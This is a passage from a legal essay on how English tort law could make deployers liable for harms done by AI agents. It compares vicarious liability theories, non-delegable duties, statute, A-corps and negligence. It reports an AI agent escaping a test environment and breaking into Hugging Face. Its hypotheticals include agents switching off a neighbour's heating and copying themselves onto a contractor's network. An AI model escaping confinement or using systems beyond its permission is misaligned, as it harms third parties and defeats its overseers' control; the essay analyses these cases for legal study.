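Even if the message is an act, under *Bird v DP* it is the company's act only if the company authorised it. Nobody at the company authorised dangerous advice, but authority for the general task may be enough, as with the car owner and the negligent driver. The company authorised the agent to answer tenants' questions about their boilers, and the message answered one of those questions.

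Authority is harder to find when an agent does something nobody had in mind. Suppose the agent, while dealing with the tenant's boiler, gets into a neighbour's heating system and switches it off. Huberman would rely on enterprise risk, the test Canadian courts use for the course of employment. Under that test, the employer's business must have significantly increased the risk of this kind of wrong, but nobody need have foreseen the particular act. In an American case, *Ira S Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a drunken coastguard sailor turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason. The ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The government had to pay because its sailors regularly crossed the dock drunk and damage of this sort was a risk of running the ship.

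For AI agents, though, enterprise risk may cover too much. Unpredictable behaviour is a characteristic risk of any system that chooses its own methods, so almost everything an agent does could count. Courts limit employers' liability partly by pointing to an employee's private purposes, as with the driver who borrows the van to move a friend's sofa. An AI agent, as Huberman notes, has no interests of its own and works only for its deployer's purposes, so it can hardly go on a frolic. Any limit would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from interference by outsiders. If a hacker takes over the agent, it is natural to treat the agent's messages as the hacker's acts. The Taskforce reached a similar result through causation. According to Slaughter and May, it thought a deployer would not usually be liable for what bad actors did with its AI, unless the danger was obvious or the deployer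 should have prevented the misuse.

Deciding what counts as reasonable care is also hard because AI systems make some mistakes that no competent human would make and avoid others that humans make every day. According to Mandagere, a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. That standard applies to programmers, but on the master's tort theory the court judges the message. Huberman would compare the machine's outward behaviour with what the law expects of a reasonable person in the circumstances. This fits Kitto's idea that the employer takes on the "objective qualities" of the conduct.

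A deployer would be liable for an agent's careless answer even if the agent were safer than people overall, because negligence depends on the conduct that did the harm. A driver with twenty clean years is still liable for one careless collision. The deployer might consider this unfair, but it would still have a good reason to use the agent. If the agent gave dangerous answers to 5 gas queries in every 100,000, where clerks would have given 50, the company would have to pay for harm from the five, but it would pay for far fewer accidents than it did with clerks.

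The comparison with a reasonable person doesn't work when no human could do the task. If an agent monitors ten thousand boilers at once and misses a faint pattern in the pressure readings, a court would need another baseline, perhaps what comparable systems achieve. Using that baseline is close to asking whether the product was defective.

Torts that depend on a state of mind are harder still. For deceit, the person making a false statement must not believe it and must intend someone else to believe it. Suppose the agent tells the tenant that an engineer inspected the boiler last month, when no engineer did. According to Slaughter and May, the Taskforce would look at the humans' state of mind, and hold a person liable only if they knew enough about what the AI would represent and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true.

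The master's tort theory leads to much the same result if, as Stevens thinks, the law attributes acts but not states of mind. The company has then made a false statement, but it has been deceitful only if a relevant human was deceitful. Huberman's argument relies on a legal "intentional stance", which treats the machine as if it had intentions, and a court could in principle extend that to deceit. That would be strange, though, because deceit is an accusation of dishonesty and nobody at the company was dishonest.

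In one sense this is strict liability, because the company pays even when no human did anything wrong. Vicarious liability has never required fault by the employer. But the message must still fall below reasonable care. Suppose the boiler's manufacturer had printed a wrong figure in its manual and the agent repeated it. A careful clerk would have done the same, so the company would owe nothing, although it would have to pay under full strict liability.

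The two would often give the same result in practice, because many AI errors that injure people would be careless if a person made them. The tenant would have to show that a careful company would not have sent the message, but would not have to explain why the system went wrong. This is probably the main attraction of the master's tort theory for victims, and presumably the reason deployers would resist it.

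### An intrusion during a test

AI systems have already done things that raise these questions. OpenAI reportedly disclosed in 2026 that an AI agent had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses this incident alongside the Legal Statement.

A disclosure of this kind is not a finding of legal liability, and English law might not govern a claim. But suppose an AI developer's agent escaped a test in a similar way and broke into someone else's system, and the system's owner sued the developer. On the servant's tort theory, the owner would have to show that a person had been careless, most obviously in setting up the test. That person's employer would then be vicariously liable. If everyone had taken reasonable care, the claim would fail.

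On the master's tort theory, the owner would first ask whether the intrusion counted as the developer's act. That looks doubtful under the rule in *Bird*, because a developer that confines an agent to a test environment has presumably not authorised it to attack anything outside. Kitto's wider test would help the owner more if the agent was still carrying out its assigned task, but against the wrong system. The court would then ask whether a careful human tester, given the same task and information, would have realised that the system was not part of the test.

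## Other ways to make the deployer liable

The tenant could recover the £40,000 through vicarious liability only by persuading an English court to revive the master's tort theory. Legal writers have proposed at least five other ways to make a deployer pay. None requires a court to choose between the two theories, although the same disagreement arises in most of them.

### The agent as an instrument

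Seng and Tan see no need to treat an AI agent as anyone's legal agent, because it is a tool and whatever it does is its user's own act. They rely partly on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. Under the Restatement, only a person can be an agent, and a person must be able to hold rights and owe duties, so objects and animals don't qualify. But in one of its examples, an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays the shop later. If the dog goes one evening without a command, the owner has still bought the beer through the dog and owes the shop for it.

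Courts have long treated machines this way in contract cases. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a garage made a contract with a driver when the machine at its entrance issued a ticket. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a company's trading software bought cryptocurrency at the wrong exchange rates, and the Singapore Court of Appeal let the company keep it.

The user in these cases made a contract without looking at the transaction. Seng and Tan do not take the same approach in tort, though one would expect them to. That approach would amount to the master's tort theory with a tool in the servant's place. Instead, they would make the user liable in tort for "its own failure to exercise due care in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring" the agent. The property company did all of that properly, so the tenant would lose.

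This is the weak point of the instrument view. If a machine's output is the user's own act when the machine buys cryptocurrency, it is hard to see why the same isn't true when it gives gas advice. Contract law depends on what the other side could reasonably think was agreed. Negligence has an objective standard too, so it may not be enough to distinguish the cases by saying that carelessness needs a mind.

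Seng and Tan also rely on the claim that AI systems have "no true autonomy", which they made in 2021 about systems that could not handle a wide range of new tasks. That description fits current systems poorly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point to AI systems that have planned and hosted live events. This probably doesn't defeat the instrument view, because the Restatement treats a dog as an instrument even though it has a will of its own.

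### Duties that the deployer cannot delegate

A hospital that sends its blood tests to an outside laboratory still owes its patients careful testing. This duty is non-delegable. The Taskforce added a discussion of such duties to the final version of its Legal Statement. According to Mandagere, the Statement's examples include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and the duties that arise when a hospital treats patients or when work on a highway endangers the people using it.

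The Taskforce's main example is an NHS Trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare that the Trust has taken responsibility for providing. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points out that the Trust could then claim a contribution from the developer, unless their contract prevents it.

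A non-delegable duty would not help the tenant. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe such duties as rare and give prisons, care homes and schools as typical settings. The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), requires the claimant to be vulnerable and to some degree in the defendant's care. A tenant emailing about a boiler is not in the property company's care in that sense.

The patient has a better claim under *Woodland*. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise the case, the defendant is liable if the contractor performed the delegated work negligently. If the tool misses a tumour because the developer tested it carelessly, the Trust must pay. But if the tool misses the tumour even though the developer tested it thoroughly and the radiologist was right to rely on it, no contractor was negligent. The tool can't be negligent either, because it owes no duties, so the claim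 fails.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises that a Trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. But it also warns that if a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output, the defendant will argue that nobody broke a duty, and the patient may have to pursue the developer or supplier instead.

Which half prevails depends on what the Trust has to ensure. If it must ensure that the patient gets a careful diagnosis, a court can ask whether a careful radiologist would have missed the tumour, and the tool's legal status is irrelevant. This is very close to the master's tort theory, since the Trust breaches its own duty through the tool's performance. But if the Trust answers only for the negligence of those it delegates to, the patient must show that a person was negligent, much as the servant's tort theory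 requires a tort by the employee. The Taskforce's example doesn't settle this, because anyone arguing about whose fault a defect is already assumes that somebody was at fault.

### A statute

Parliament could make businesses liable for their AI systems even when no human at the business was careless. Lim and Morgan, in *Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, credit this proposal to Phillip Morgan, who wrote the chapter *Tort Law and AI* and argues for a statutory form of vicarious liability in commercial settings.

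Morgan wants the statute to keep tort law "tech-impartial", so that victims don't lose rights when software replaces an employee. Morgan considers the claims victims could already bring, including negligence, non-delegable duty and product liability, and finds them inadequate.

This principle also explains why Morgan's statute would not make businesses pay for everything. Britain already has a more generous scheme for self-driving cars, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which gives victims a direct claim against the vehicle's insurer. In the same handbook, James Goudkamp points out that the Act favours these victims over other people hurt on the roads. A pedestrian hit by an ordinary car has to prove that the driver was negligent, even though which kind of car hits a pedestrian is a matter of luck.

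Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* goes further and proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. This scheme would cover the burns in the misprinted boiler manual case, even though the company would owe nothing if a clerk had sent the email. A statute that treats software and clerks alike needs a standard of care for the software, and Morgan's chapter discusses what that standard should be.

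Such a statute could follow either the master's tort or the servant's tort theory, depending on its wording. It could make the business liable as if an employee had sent the message, or as if the business itself had sent it. Only the first version might help the homeowner who writes in from another town.

The main difficulty is practical. Parliament would have to pass the statute and decide what it covers, and Lim and Morgan acknowledge that AI has no accepted definition. A chatbot that gives gas advice would clearly count as AI and a spreadsheet that works out service intervals probably would not, but a good deal of commercial software lies in between.

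### Legal agents that are not legal persons

Courts might reach a similar result without an Act of Parliament by adopting Huberman's category of legal agents without personhood. The deployer would be liable only if the machine's conduct fell below reasonable care, but no human would need to be at fault.

Huberman attributes the act itself to the deployer, not merely the liability, which puts the proposal closer to the master's tort theory. Huberman also gives a reason to think this theory suits machines better than employees. The common law lets an employer recover the damages from the employee, as the House of Lords held in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957). The employer should have no such right if the employee's act were really its own, and Huberman accepts this as a sound objection to treating the two as a single wrongdoer. The objection does not apply to an AI agent, which has no money and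 cannot be sued.

A legal agent normally agrees to act for someone and owes that person loyalty, but the law doesn't recognize an AI agent as able to do either. Seng and Tan note that even a child who acts as an agent must understand enough to consent. Huberman replies that these requirements exist because human agents have interests that might conflict with the principal's, and that they are unnecessary for a machine because it works only for its deployer's purposes.

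Arbel and colleagues reject that premise. They argue that AI agents already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, because the goals come from a mix of training, instructions and stored memories that nobody fully controls. If they are right, Huberman's answer about loyalty looks weak. But the proposal might work without that answer, since employees also have their own goals, and employers are still liable for their torts.

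Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, reaches a broader version of the same result through *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the American name for an employer's vicarious liability. Lior compares AI systems to "judgment-proof" agents, people from whom a victim can't recover anything. The principal has to pay instead and, unlike the victim, can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system. Lior thinks that comparisons with animals, products and even slaves are all attempts to find a human in control.

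The comparison leaves out the employee's own liability. A penniless delivery driver who runs someone over is still liable even if he can't pay, so on the servant's tort theory the employer has a liability to bear. An AI agent has no liability for the deployer to bear. Lior's points about precautions and insurance may be good reasons for making deployers strictly liable, but they don't depend on the machine resembling an employee. Huberman would not go that far, and argues that liability for every harm an AI agent causes would be "foreign to tort law".

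### Legal personality and the A-corp

If an AI agent could owe duties, the servant's tort theory could apply. The agent would owe the tenant a duty of care and breach it, and its liability could pass to the property company. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a legal status for autonomous robots, with registration and compulsory insurance.

One obstacle is deciding what counts as an agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that offers to speed up a household's internet connection. It launches seventeen copies of itself, which query other companies' models, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the systems no longer exist. It is unclear how many agents took part, let alone which one did wrong.

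Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its human owner would give a digital certificate to a managing AI system, which could pass limited permissions to others. Every act of the A-corp would have to carry the certificate. Because the managing systems need money and computing power to pursue their goals, Arbel and colleagues expect them to take precautions against losing these in a lawsuit.

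Suppose the property company puts its email agent into an A-corp with £500 in the bank. On the servant's tort theory, the A-corp is liable to the tenant for £40,000 but can pay only £500. To recover the rest from the property company, the tenant would have to show that the A-corp was the company's employee or something close to it. That looks difficult, because a separate business hired to do a job is usually an independent contractor, and customers are not vicariously liable for their contractors. The company also owns the A-corp, but Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners could be responsible where they could reasonably have averted the harm, and this company took reasonable care. The A-corp might therefore protect the deployer from the claim it was meant to make possible, though the tenant would still be £500 better off than under the present law.

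An A-corp with £500 also has little more reason to avoid a £40,000 fire than a £500 one. Seng and Tan argue that legal personality needs something to make responsibility real, as disclosed share capital does for companies. A minimum capital requirement would help, and compulsory insurance would help more. But if an insurer will pay for the fire anyway, a statute could require the property company to buy the insurance, without creating a new kind of company.

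Under the proposal, an A-corp has legally done nothing unless its certificate is attached to the act. This rule is sensible for contracts, where the other side can ask to see the certificate, but it works less well for accidents. If an agent gets into a neighbour's heating system and switches it off, it is unlikely to have attached a certificate, and without one the A-corp has legally not acted.

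### Relying on negligence and product liability

Many lawyers think existing law is enough. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with these harms without a special regime. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the liability standard for companies that develop and release foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which most AI agents run.

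Negligence can be more useful than its critics sometimes allow, because courts can help victims who can't see inside a system. Mandagere explains that if a developer should have recorded what went into its system but didn't, a court may read the victim's evidence generously and the developer's critically. Seng and Tan add that when the nature of an accident suggests carelessness, the party holding the records may have to produce them.

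These rules help a tenant when someone was careless but the tenant can't prove it. They don't help if the property company opens all its files and they show that everyone took care. Such cases may be uncommon now, while many businesses are still learning how to test these systems, but they will continue to occur because even careful use will cause some harm. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* describes AI decision-making as inherently imperfect, like human decision-making, with outcomes that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate.

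Product liability requires a defective product but not carelessness, and the claim is mainly against the producer. According to Clyde & Co, software on its own fits awkwardly within the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Radiology equipment with built-in AI might count as a product, but a chatbot used by a clinician might not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review the definition of a product.

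A wider definition would not solve the tenant's problem. The tenant's claim is about one bad message, but product liability depends on whether the system that sent it was defective, and a system can make a careless-looking mistake without being defective. Huberman borrows an example from the American law professor Ryan Abbott, in which a crane operator misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. That is a simple negligence case. If a computer operating the crane makes the same misjudgment, the passer-by has to show that the product was defective, which can mean paying experts to examine its code. The email agent would also be hard to call defective if it gave dangerous gas advice only a tenth as often as human clerks do.

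A defender of negligence can accept all this and say that the tenant should lose, because people suffer plenty of harm that is nobody's fault and the tenant could have bought contents insurance. That is consistent, but the defender then has to explain why the company should pay when a clerk writes the same message, even if the company chose and trained the clerk impeccably. The clerk's carelessness is a good explanation on the servant's tort theory, but not on the master's tort theory, under which the company pays for its own breach and not for the clerk's.

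| Route | What makes the deployer liable | Must a human have been careless? | Closest theory | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Harm done through its own tool | Yes, for Seng and Tan | Master's tort, if courts judge the output itself | Treats contract and tort differently without a clear reason |
| Non-delegable duty | Careless performance of a duty it owes the victim | Unsettled; the deployer need not be | Master's tort, on the wider reading | Rare, and uncertain when nobody was careless |
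| Statute | Substandard conduct by AI in its business | No | Depends on the wording | Needs legislation and a definition of AI |
| Agent without personality | Substandard conduct by its AI (Huberman) or any accident its AI causes (Lior) | No | Master's tort for Huberman | An agent in law has to be a person |
| Personality or A-corp | A tort by the AI entity, if the liability can pass to the deployer | Not for the entity's liability; probably for its owner's | Servant's tort | The entity may have no assets and may not be an employee |
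| Existing negligence and product liability | Its own or its staff's carelessness; defects are mainly the producer's liability | Yes for negligence, no for defects | Servant's tort, for careless staff | No claim if everyone was careful and nobody can show a defect |
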